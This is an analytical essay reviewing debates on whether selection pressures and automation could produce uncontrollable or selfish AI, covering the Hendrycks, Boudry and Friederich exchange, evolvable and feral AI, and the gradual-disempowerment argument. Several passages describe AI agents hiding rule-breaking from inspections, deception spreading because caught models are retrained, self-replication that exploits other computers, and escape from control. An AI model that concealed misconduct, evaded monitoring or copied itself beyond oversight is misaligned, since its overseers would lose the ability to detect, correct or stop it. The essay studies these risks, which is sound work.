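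Dogs also meet the Lewontin conditions, and people have bred most of them to be meek. A dog that attacks a human is likely to be put down, or at least kept from breeding, so aggressive dogs tend to leave fewer offspring. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions halfway through his argument. They say he uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts selfishness from examples such as the lion and the liver fluke, which nobody bred.

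Hendrycks's information-centred sense of "selfish" doesn't answer this objection. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears. That description gives no reason to fear spaniels, and Boudry and Friederich find it pointless, though not strictly false, because breeders' preferences already explain the ears.

In one respect the comparison with dogs may even understate their case. In a plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry points out that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, which still kick when distressed. Their wild ancestors had evolved it long before any farmer came along. AI has no wild ancestors, so developers would not have to breed that instinct out of it. They would only have to avoid putting it in. (Developers train language models on human writing,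 which is full of people trying to stay alive, so this is less reassuring than it would be for a machine built from nothing.)

Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs for viciousness, and an army might select AIs for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies. In their view, domestication rules out only selfishness that develops against the breeders' wishes.

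They also accept that the result could be as bad as Hendrycks fears if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. This might happen if someone releases such an AI by accident, or if a rogue actor deliberately sets up a contest for survival. Through the collaboration, Boudry came to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich, who had been the more worried of the two, now worries less about evolution but still worries about other routes to disaster.

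AIs that improve themselves fit awkwardly into this scheme, because they could plan their own development and so might escape human control without being subject to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich expect such planning to prevent natural selection. They may be right, but the argument from domestication was reassuring only because people chose the traits, and in this case the AIs would choose them.

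### The sign of the covariance

The disagreement is over whether the covariance between fitness and weak constraints in the Price equation is positive or negative. In the earlier example, weakly constrained agents started at 10% of the population and spread because each left 1.2 copies, while each strict agent left 1.0. If users instead dislike weakly constrained agents and tend to drop them, each might leave only 0.9 copies. Mean fitness is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.99, and the covariance is 0.09 − (0.99 × 0.10) = −0.009. Dividing by mean fitness gives a change of −0.0091 in the weakly constrained agents' share, which falls from 10% to 9.1%. After ten rounds it is 3.7%, and it drops below 1% in the twenty-third.

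Hendrycks and his critics can both accept this arithmetic. He thinks the covariance between selfishness and success will be positive, but they see no good reason to expect this as long as people are selecting the AIs.

People's preferences alone don't determine whether selection favors weakly constrained agents, because people can only drop the agents they catch. Suppose a weakly constrained agent leaves 1.2 copies if its owner never finds out what it does and 0.9 if the owner finds out. These agents average exactly 1.0 copies when owners catch two-thirds of them. If owners catch fewer, weak constraints spread, even though every owner who found out disapproved. If owners scrap every offender they catch, the threshold falls to one in six, the same as when people corrected the agents' copies.

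Boudry and Friederich respond to the objection that AIs might hide their selfishness. They argue that it is nearly circular, since an AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide it. They add that a properly Darwinian story would still need many generations in which AIs become slightly more selfish each time and designers never respond effectively.

The charge of circularity isn't quite right, because selection only has to favour a trait that some individuals already have. If a few agents hide their rule-breaking for any reason, such as imitating people who did the same, inspections that miss most of them will leave those agents overrepresented. An agent doesn't need to care about its own survival to do this, because hiding a broken rule can also help it finish the job. The objection that selection needs many generations without an effective response is harder to answer. Developers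 do notice some bad behaviour and train against it, and Hendrycks's argument depends on those efforts continuing to fail.

### Hendrycks's answer

In his appendix, Hendrycks answers that choices made under competitive pressure amount to natural selection, because people would seldom make them if they were free to put safety first. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He also quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

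Boudry and Friederich agree with the remark but think it is beside the point. Someone predicting whether a breeder's puppies will bite has to consider the breeder, even though a biologist asking only whether selection is taking place doesn't.

Competition can also push towards safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards. By Hendrycks's definition, these are also cases of natural selection. If the term covers both an airline that tightens its security and a company that loosens its agents' rules, calling something natural selection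 doesn't help predict which of them will win. His answer therefore fails to defend his second premise, that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. The evidence for that premise came from animals that nobody bred, and once he counts every market as natural selection, he needs evidence from markets.

The airline comparison is imperfect because crashes kill the airline's own customers and make the news, whereas the customer of a law-breaking agent may profit from harm that falls on strangers and never comes to light. Boudry and Friederich also note that nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI can go wrong in far more ways. They add that engineers understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. To this last point they reply that breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing any genetics, though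 they admit that crops sometimes turned poisonous, as potatoes often did.

A better argument in Hendrycks's answer is that competition selects among the people choosing AIs as well as among the AIs. Suppose careful firms that will never use a weakly constrained agent have nine-tenths of the market, and firms that use nothing else have the rest. No firm changes its policy, so each "breeder" gets exactly what it wants. But if the lax firms grow 5% faster each year, they will have half the market after about 45 years, and sooner if careful firms start to copy them. There was little of this competition in dog breeding, because a breeder of gentle spaniels was in no danger of losing business to a breeder of fighting dogs.

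This version doesn't depend on whether the process is called natural selection. But it requires lax firms to grow faster, and fines, lawsuits or nervous customers could make them grow more slowly. The 45 years also matter, because much of the urgency in Hendrycks's argument comes from AI generations that last minutes, while firms usually rise and fall over years. Selection among firms would be fast only if they imitated one another quickly.

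Boudry applies similar reasoning to rival states in his summary of *The Selfish Machine*. A government may want killer robots, but it doesn't want robots that turn on it, so even an arms race shouldn't reward disloyalty. This is a fair reply to the claim that competition breeds AIs with their own ambitions, but it doesn't address the worry about agents that serve their owners faithfully in ways that harm everyone else.

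Hendrycks makes another point that holds whichever definition is used. People can select AIs the way breeders select animals only if they can get rid of the ones they don't want. Once people depend on an AI, they may be unable to drop it whatever they think of it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and redesign it to be secure.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. In ecosystems,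 they write, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them in Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

Boudry and Friederich drew almost the same line between domesticated and feral AI, but the biologists and Steels are much less confident that breeding is safe. According to an illustration in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control the animals. AI developers select for intelligence, and people's advantage in intelligence is much of what lets them control anything.

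The Price equation shows what this objection requires. Suppose customers care only about capability, and each extra unit of capability adds *b* to an AI's fitness. Then

Cov(fitness, resistance to control) = *b* × Cov(capability, resistance to control)

If more capable AIs also tend to be harder to control, resistance to control will spread even though no customer wants it. Under the stricter test in Hendrycks's appendix, this would not count as natural selection, because the resistance does not help cause the AI's success, but people would be no better off.

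Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, denies that ability and resistance to control go together. Programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control now than when they lost to amateurs. The example shows that a program can become more able without becoming more resistant. But a chess program is good only at chess, and the abilities that would make an AI hard to control include predicting what its overseers will check. Developers who want a useful assistant do select for such abilities.

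The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained network, and people want different things from these models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry answers that dog breeding was never centralised either, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish. If some breeders want AIs that hook users or attack computer systems, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did with cigarettes. This is a good answer to the claim that selection has become blind, but it is less relevant to the danger, because a single badly behaved lineage could be enough to cause harm if nobody has the power to recall it.

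He is more persuasive about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the three cited as a sign that AI research was gradually becoming an ecosystem. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. The agents modify themselves, but their chance of leaving descendants depends mostly on their scores on two sets of programming problems, which people chose.

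That summer, in *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited Hendrycks to support their view that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Evaluators can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Müller et al. also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They conceded that evolution had not produced this ability, but the ability removes one of the barriers between the breeder scenario and the ecosystem.

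Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that dog breeders could judge only by behaviour and appearance too. He also denied that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. When a moth's wings mimic something else, by contrast, the genes for the pattern spread. This argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which argued that deception lowers an AI's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If laboratories retrain the models they catch deceiving, then avoiding detection is an advantage. That advantage goes to the variant that developers keep and build on rather than to the individual copy, just as the advantage of mimicry goes to the moth's genes rather than to the moth.

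Boudry and the team disagree less about feral AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the team's warning that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks some will probably still get loose eventually. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting feral ones. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails, so an escaped AI might keep much of the docility its developers gave it.

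Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. But parasites and predators need the species they live on, and a feral AI might not need people. Boudry acknowledges a major exception, that humans drove several large animals to extinction. He answers that those animals were no match for humans, while feral AIs would face capable domesticated ones. The outcome would then depend on whether the domesticated AIs stay loyal and remain as capable as the feral ones.

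People would still need a way to recognise when breeding has turned into something else. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking the whole system around a model for five properties: it can start new copies of itself, its prompts, memories or code persist from one version to the next, something alters them, some versions get used more than others, and it can reach outside resources such as cloud computing. If a company's agents rewrite their own instructions, keep the changes and get more work when they do well, the system already has three of the five properties, even if an employee still approves every new copy.

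## The argument that institutions will stop needing people

Suppose people kept full control over which AIs to build and keep, and every AI did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues would still expect people to lose their influence. They are less concerned with what AIs are like than with the economies, cultures and states that will come to run on them, and they make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states shape people's lives, and at present they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
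2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They do it deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
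5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues use "implicit alignment" for the influence people have because they are needed, and "explicit alignment" for the influence they exert deliberately. Even if nobody votes for it, a factory owner who cares nothing for the local town has to pay people enough to turn up, and gains if they are healthy and can read.

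In a January 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Duvenaud said that governments treat people well mostly because they need them. Even North Korea, he pointed out, has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He thinks people have little control over their governments even in democracies, and that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries mainly because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

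Much explicit alignment also depends on people being needed. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott hurts a company only if it needs the boycotters' money. So for strikes and boycotts, the third claim follows almost directly from the second. Votes are different, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. The argument needs a further reason why a government that no longer depends on its citizens would stop holding elections or acting on the results.

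According to Kulveit and colleagues, people find it hard to see how much implicit alignment matters because they have never lived without it. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody has observed what happens when implicit alignment disappears, so the evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that depend on oil revenue.

| | Explicit alignment | Implicit alignment | What could replace people |
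|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Choosing what to buy, striking, boycotting | Companies need workers, and customers with wages | AI labour, and trade between automated companies |
| Culture | Choosing what to read, watch and teach | Ideas need human minds to create them and pass them on | AI writers, advisers and companions |
| State | Voting, protesting, going to court | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Taxes on AI profits, automated police and administration |

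### The economy

Consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of gross domestic product in the United States, and labour receives about 60% of income. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show how much of the economy depends on ordinary people's wages and spending. By choosing how to spend their wages, people influence what companies make. Workers can also influence companies by refusing to do something dangerous or telling a newspaper about it.

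AI would break this circle by doing the work that people now earn wages for. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could compete with people at nearly everything, including whatever new work they move to.

Economists often reply that hiring a person is always profitable at some wage. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he accepts this in principle, but employing anyone has costs besides the wage. Companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do a person's work for less than it costs to feed the person. So the argument only requires wages to fall far enough that they no longer buy much influence, even if people can still find jobs.

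Companies that stopped paying people could still have customers, since automated companies could sell to one another, as they do in Critch and Russell's production web. The size of that trade is harder to predict, because at first the companies would still make profits for human shareholders, who could spend the money on whatever they liked.

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would push companies to adopt AI faster and more completely than people would choose. The most familiar is competition, in which slower companies lose business to more automated ones, as in the production web. They also expect AI to eventually make better decisions, not just faster ones. Institutions could then replace people even without being greedy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives the example of a hospital in a society that loves people and would like to keep them in work. Once machines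 operate more safely than human surgeons, the hospital would put patients at risk by letting a human operate.

Institutions also face pressure to use AI because it scales easily. Training an accountant takes years, while copying an AI that does accounts takes moments and some computing power. To grow quickly, an industry will therefore add AIs rather than people, even if it never dismisses anyone.

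The law adds to the pressure because it regulates human work far more heavily than AI work. Suppose a person and an AI can do a job equally well for $50,000 a year, but payroll taxes and compulsory benefits add $10,000 to the cost of employing the person. The employer saves $10,000 a year by choosing the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect this gap in regulation to last because regulators move more slowly than the technology. A government could remove this pressure more easily than the other three.

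The last pressure is that people who expect AI to take over a profession stop investing in human skills before it does. A law firm that expects AI to do the work of senior lawyers in ten years has less reason to train junior ones now. Ten years later, it will have few senior lawyers and will need the AI whether or not the forecast was right.

These pressures are among the better-argued parts of the paper, but they only explain why companies would adopt AI, and most would apply equally to earlier technologies such as tractors. The conclusion that people will lose influence depends on a further premise, that displaced workers will have no other work to move to, which is a forecast about AI's future abilities.

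People may start to lose influence well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Douglas, Duvenaud and others of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AIs that outperform people working without AI. If such teams win out even though their work expresses different values from the work of people alone, important work can drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

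The fourth claim is that some of the economy's incentives are already bad for people. In conversation with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know it is low quality, but they would get fewer views if they made something more worthwhile. If each video-maker had a perfectly obedient AI, the AIs would make more effective clickbait. Better tools could also help people notice such traps and agree to avoid them, and Duvenaud says it is not at all clear which effect would be stronger in the long run.

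### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean the beliefs, habits, stories and art that people pass on to one another. Drawing on theories of cultural evolution, they argue that ideas have so far needed living people to hold and spread them, which limits how harmful an idea can be. If a belief kills everyone who holds it, or stops them from raising children, soon nobody is left to spread it.

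Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the extreme example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. A crusade in the 13th century did much to destroy them. But this limit has never protected people much, because an idea can survive as long as enough of the people who hold it are alive to pass it on, even if they are miserable.

AI could remove even this protection, because an idea could spread from one AI to another without any person believing it. Duvenaud expects AIs to develop norms and opinions of their own as they talk to each other more. People also spend a growing share of their time talking to AIs, which gives ideas a new way to reach them. Kulveit and colleagues say companionship is one of the things machines may come to provide more competitively than people.

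In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but so many users were intensely attached to the older model that the company kept it available. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud called this an early sign of how people might come to demand resources for AIs. He agreed that it was not itself a case of disempowerment, since the users wanted more GPT-4o and got it.

He expects a greater danger while people still have votes or vetoes that matter. Anyone who wanted a different outcome would then have a strong incentive to change people's minds, and AI would be the best available means. Changes in culture could therefore lead people to lose the power they still have elsewhere.

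Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI-assisted coups, has objected that people who still have money will decide what gets made, even if AIs make it. In reply, Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that some AIs might always make money by producing culture for people, but that this would be a niche beside a much larger exchange among machines. His reply implies that culture depends on the economy, so if people keep their wealth, they keep a culture that caters to them, though it may no longer have much effect on anyone else.

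The argument about culture is the least developed of the three. It gives a good reason to think that a limit on harmful ideas will disappear, but that alone doesn't show that they will win. A culture that no longer depends on people could become hostile or indifferent to them, or it could continue to favor them.

### The state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments depend on citizens for money, force and administration. Money is the simplest case. In a made-up economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60 in wages and owners of capital receive 40. The state taxes all income at 30%, so it collects 30, including 18 from wages. Companies then automate, and output rises to 400 while wages fall to 40. The tax rate stays the same.

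| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 360 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 120 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 18 | 12 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |

The state's revenue has quadrupled from 30 to 120, while the share from wages has fallen from 60% to 10%. Before automation, if a government had treated workers so badly that half of them stopped working, it would have lost 9 of its 30 in revenue directly, and more as companies ran short of staff. After automation, it would lose 6 of its 120, and most companies would hardly be affected.

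Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to act against their fellow citizens. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if someone announces on the radio today that they are the new president, officials can phone soldiers they know to find out whether it is true, and the plotter has to persuade many people to go along. With a robot army, the plotter would only need to control the few accounts that give it orders.

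The legal system also depends on people, who write the laws, interpret them and decide when to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work because it will be quicker and more consistent. Laws that AIs draft for other AIs to apply could become too complicated for people to understand, and a citizen who wanted to challenge a decision would need an AI to explain it.

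Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours several examples from Canada of economic need protecting people's freedom. He thinks that public health officials would have kept COVID lockdowns in place for longer if the government hadn't needed people to go back to work. More recently, the province of New Brunswick banned walking in the woods because of the risk of fire but allowed industry to continue there. He also mentioned the lorry drivers who protested against a vaccine requirement by parking in the capital and honking for weeks. People couldn't protest this way in an automated economy, because they would have no lorries to park.

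The ban on walking supports his point best, because the government restricted unproductive activity while allowing productive activity. Lockdowns ended for several reasons, including vaccines and voters' impatience, and the examples don't show how much each contributed.

These arguments show that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens and that citizens would have fewer ways to make them, but not that governments would act on the change. Wiblin doubted that Britain would cancel elections just because its people had stopped working, since the public and many officials would still want democracy. Duvenaud agreed that any change would be slow, with support for democracy weakening over time.

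He also said it matters little whether a human or an AI is in charge. He would worry less about an AI government that needed people than about a human dictator who didn't. This is probably the clearest statement of how the argument differs from most accounts of AI takeover, and it implies that keeping a human at the head of every government would not remove the danger.

### Why the three systems would not correct one another

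If the economy stops providing for people, the obvious remedy is for the state to support them. Suppose the government in the example pays wage-earners 40 out of its revenue of 120. Their income before tax is now 80, a third more than before automation, and the government still has far more left to spend than it did then.

But half of that income now comes from payments that the government can end. Before automation, wage-earners paid the state 18 and received no transfer. Now they pay 12 and receive 40, so they cost the state 28. If the government ended the payments, it would have another 40 to spend, and the wage-earners' income would fall to 40, a third less than before automation. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The transfer makes up for people's lost economic influence, but only by making them rely more on their political influence, at a time when the state needs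 them less.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the same problem arises when people try to use any one of the systems to correct another. If people can't rely on the state, they might rely on a culture that values human beings and shames politicians who neglect them. Culture would then have to protect people on its own, while AIs produce more and more of it. In the past, when one system failed, the others could often still help. Here AIs would be replacing people in all three, so the systems would weaken together.

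Companies that profit from replacing workers would also use their money to resist attempts to correct this and to win friendlier laws, which would let them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to defeat many attempts to protect people's economic position by law.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes reverse it. The example gives this objection some support. Wage-earners who depend on the state for half their income have a strong reason to organise, and a state with four times its old revenue can easily afford to satisfy them.

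Duvenaud draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He told 80,000 Hours that people whose only income comes from the state would become something like full-time activists, each group campaigning for a larger payment. Recipients would do nothing to increase the money available, so paying one group more would often mean paying another less. Governments that allowed this activism would be unstable, and he expects them to restrict protest to survive, especially if they compete with countries that already restrict it.

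Wiblin noticed a tension in this account, in which people lose political power because they have become so good at using it. He also doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to leave a government no choice. Duvenaud answered that governments might avoid the race by coordinating early. Neither could point to much evidence, and it is still uncertain whether mass dependence on the state would produce a powerful movement or a crackdown.

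Even if the systems do reinforce one another's failures, the losses may level off. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose leads to the loss of half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial economic loss of 10 points then causes a political loss of 5, which causes a further economic loss of 2.5, and so on in ever smaller steps. The losses level off at about 13.3 points of economic influence and 6.7 points of political influence. If each point lost in one system instead caused a loss of more than a point in the other, the losses would grow with every round until people had no influence left. The reasons that Kulveit and colleagues give show that the systems can make one another worse, but not that the effect is strong enough for the losses to keep growing. The claim that the loss would be irreversible depends heavily on whether the effect is that strong.

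### Why obedient AIs would not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues think obedient AIs would not be enough to keep humans in control, because companies and governments will deploy most AIs. An AI that faithfully serves a company helps the company do whatever its market rewards.

An honest adviser can't always help either. A factory owner who would like to keep her staff might ask her AI what will happen if she does. It tells her truthfully that her competitors are automating and that she will be bankrupt within three years, so she automates. Every other owner in the industry may have received the same good advice and followed it with the same regret. To keep their staff, the owners needed an agreement with one another.

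An AI could propose such an agreement, and Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AIs that are truly loyal to ordinary people are the biggest reason for hope. He gave two reasons why they might still fail. People sometimes see a disaster coming, such as a world war, and can't coordinate to prevent it. Governments also may not let citizens have such AIs at all. A government has good reasons to forbid AIs from helping to build bombs, but it will also be tempted to forbid them from organising an effective protest. Officials might then have AIs that do whatever they ask, while everyone else has a restricted civilian version.

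The argument about permission is in some ways less original than the argument about coordination. If a government weakens its citizens by restricting their AIs, some people are taking power from others, and the AIs are working as those people intend. Kulveit and colleagues' more distinctive claim is that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. That claim depends on coordination remaining difficult even when everyone has excellent advice, and they give reasons to fear this but don't show that it is likely.

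### From lost influence to extinction

In the example, the wage-earners' income has risen by a third, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 20%, even counting the transfer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that a booming economy could hide it. Someone who has more income and can buy better medicine and entertainment every year may not notice that companies and politicians give people like them less attention.

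Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, could follow even if their incomes never fell. Suppose food, housing and energy cost the wage-earners 30 before automation, half their income. If automated companies compete for the same land and electricity to run factories and data centres, and this triples the cost of those necessities to 90, an income of 80 will no longer cover them.

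Duvenaud expects a long and fairly pleasant interval before anything like this happens. He told 80,000 Hours that most goods and services would get cheaper, and that people might live for years in luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The danger would come once that economy had doubled so many times that land or energy ran short. A family living on its own acre might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of digital minds that others found more deserving. Property taxes already push some old people out of houses larger than they need, and he thinks a similar tax could push humans off their land.

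Wiblin asked why people wouldn't have secured a permanent share of the Earth by then, given how small the planet is beside the resources of space. Duvenaud replied that they would need someone to make the deal with. Monkeys in a forest next to a city may be safe if a single government decides to protect the forest, but if the city grows house by house, someone next door will always gain by taking a little more of the forest. He concluded that stable good outcomes probably require strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening. But he admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep receiving a small share of the wealth forever.

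The paper covers the step to extinction in one sentence of its executive summary. Kulveit and colleagues reason that because the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, extinction or something similar could plausibly follow. This is the weakest step in the argument. Survival takes far fewer resources than flourishing, and a very rich economy could keep everyone alive with a small share of its resources if anyone with power cared even slightly about doing so. For extinction to follow, something would have to take away even that small share, and they don't say what would.

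Duvenaud's forecast relies on this step less than the paper does. He told 80,000 Hours that people will most likely lose some influence gradually, and that something quicker, such as a coup, will follow once they have lost touch with the army and the government. This is easier to believe than people slowly starving amid plenty, but it makes gradual disempowerment a cause of sudden takeover rather than an alternative to it.

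The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on extinction, because Kulveit and colleagues also count a permanent loss of control over the future as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes extinction from an outcome in which people survive, and might even prosper, but are permanently disempowered. The argument then depends more on whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests judging this by whether people could still take back the work in practice, whatever their legal rights. A hospital may have the right to switch off the AI that runs it but be unable to because nobody on the staff remembers how to do the AI's work. Backup systems, human experts and rehearsed procedures would make the AI easier to switch off, so the loss is permanent only if people let all of these lapse.

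If humans survive, proponents of the argument also have to explain what is wrong with a comfortable life in a world that AIs run. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson complains that the paper seems to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. Duvenaud partly agrees. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a good future probably involves handing over most decisions eventually, provided that people would approve of the results if the AIs ever asked them. But he objects to a handover that nobody chose, in which competition determines what happens next.

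## The reply that human owners and loyal AIs keep people in charge

Companies and governments that no longer need workers would still have shareholders and officials. If AIs do what they are told, those people can tell them to stop, so many critics of Kulveit and colleagues accept that most people might lose influence but doubt that everyone would. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AIs or end with a few humans holding power. He grants that all humans could lose power even with aligned AIs, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

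### Owners who can see what is happening

A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers often debate, based a similar case on three properties that the world has now and that the commenter expects it to keep:

- **Baseline alignment.** Developers who want to stop their AIs from lying outrageously or tampering with measurements can do so fairly easily. The commenter was not very confident of this, and put the chance that AIs able to replace humans would scheme against them at perhaps 20%.
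- **No strong AI rights before full alignment.** No powerful society gives very productive AIs strong property rights until it is fairly confident that they share human values. AIs may run companies, but humans own the profits.
- **No hot global war.** People never find themselves in a conflict so desperate that risking humanity's destruction seems like a good idea.

With these properties, shareholders would know what their AIs were doing and could give them other work. Politicians could replace a system that had obviously terrible results, even if nobody understood how it worked. The commenter conceded that if any of the three properties failed, the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make that property hard to restore.

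One of the paper's authors replied that people could lose a great deal of power without any of the properties failing completely. Companies do much of their harm through ruthless optimisation, without outright lies. AIs with no legal rights might still make most decisions, because competition would reward owners who let them. The author also doubted that owners are well informed even now, and admitted having little idea what the companies in their own share portfolio were doing.

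The commenter had a good answer to the last point. Shareholders know little about their companies and still get paid, which is why people are happy to buy shares. AI-run companies would presumably pay their shareholders too, and the shareholders could spend the money however they liked. For every human to lose power, something would have to take that money away. The commenter asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ended with AIs pursuing goals no human endorsed, but nobody in the exchange supplied one.

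Davidson tried to write such a story himself. In it, about twenty companies build advanced AIs, and the most competitive ones are slightly misaligned. These AIs don't seek power, but they divert some of their effort to things that no human values. People who use them get ahead of people who don't, and come to believe that AIs deserve a share of the world or that the distant future doesn't matter. These people avoid AIs that would tell them otherwise. Eventually the misaligned AIs keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes. Nobody dies, so the people at the top have little selfish reason to intervene.

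He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change in beliefs unlikely. The argument also requires AIs to remain slightly misaligned for years, which he doubts because people would set millions of AIs to work on alignment. If those AIs were already fairly well aligned, they would probably solve the rest of the problem, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

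When Davidson assumed that alignment was solved, he could explain disempowerment only by supposing that companies would choose not to sell truthful AIs because customers preferred flattery. He thought this could happen, but expected at least the companies' own staff to want the truth. His critique therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that total disempowerment with aligned AIs is possible, but nobody has described a likely route to it.

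### Power on paper

Kulveit replied that the argument holds even if AIs are aligned, in the sense that they do what their developers want and approve of. He also thinks critics overestimate how much power the people at the top have. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the proceeds. The authority is still named after the king, but he no longer controls the money. The owners of an automated economy might likewise receive income in name but have little say over its use.

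Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power this quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because each of those kings faced people who wanted his power and could use force to get it. If AIs gained power the same way, it would look much more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

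The same commenter thought ideas had also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some aristocrats who read them came to agree that the people should have more power. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire because its own side had no writer as witty. AIs might persuade humans in a similar way, but wit would no longer be scarce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the AIs producing culture, their culture might be about as entertaining as the other side's.

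Kulveit also asked whom a government's AIs would serve. If they served the state as an institution, elected leaders might end up approving whatever the AIs proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why elected leaders wouldn't notice that they were losing control and change the AIs' instructions, and why AIs loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official goals, such as protecting its people. Governments could also make AIs answer to courts and legislatures, as civil servants do now. That would preserve human control only if judges and legislators still understood enough to overrule the AIs.

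### Whether competition would force owners to let go

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and colleagues understate their case. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment the default outcome even if developers solve alignment and everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys its user. He says people first have to align AIs and survive their misuse, which he calls Phase 1, and then find a stable arrangement in which humans still control the future even though AIs are much more capable, which he calls Phase 2. He knows of no good proposal for Phase 2.

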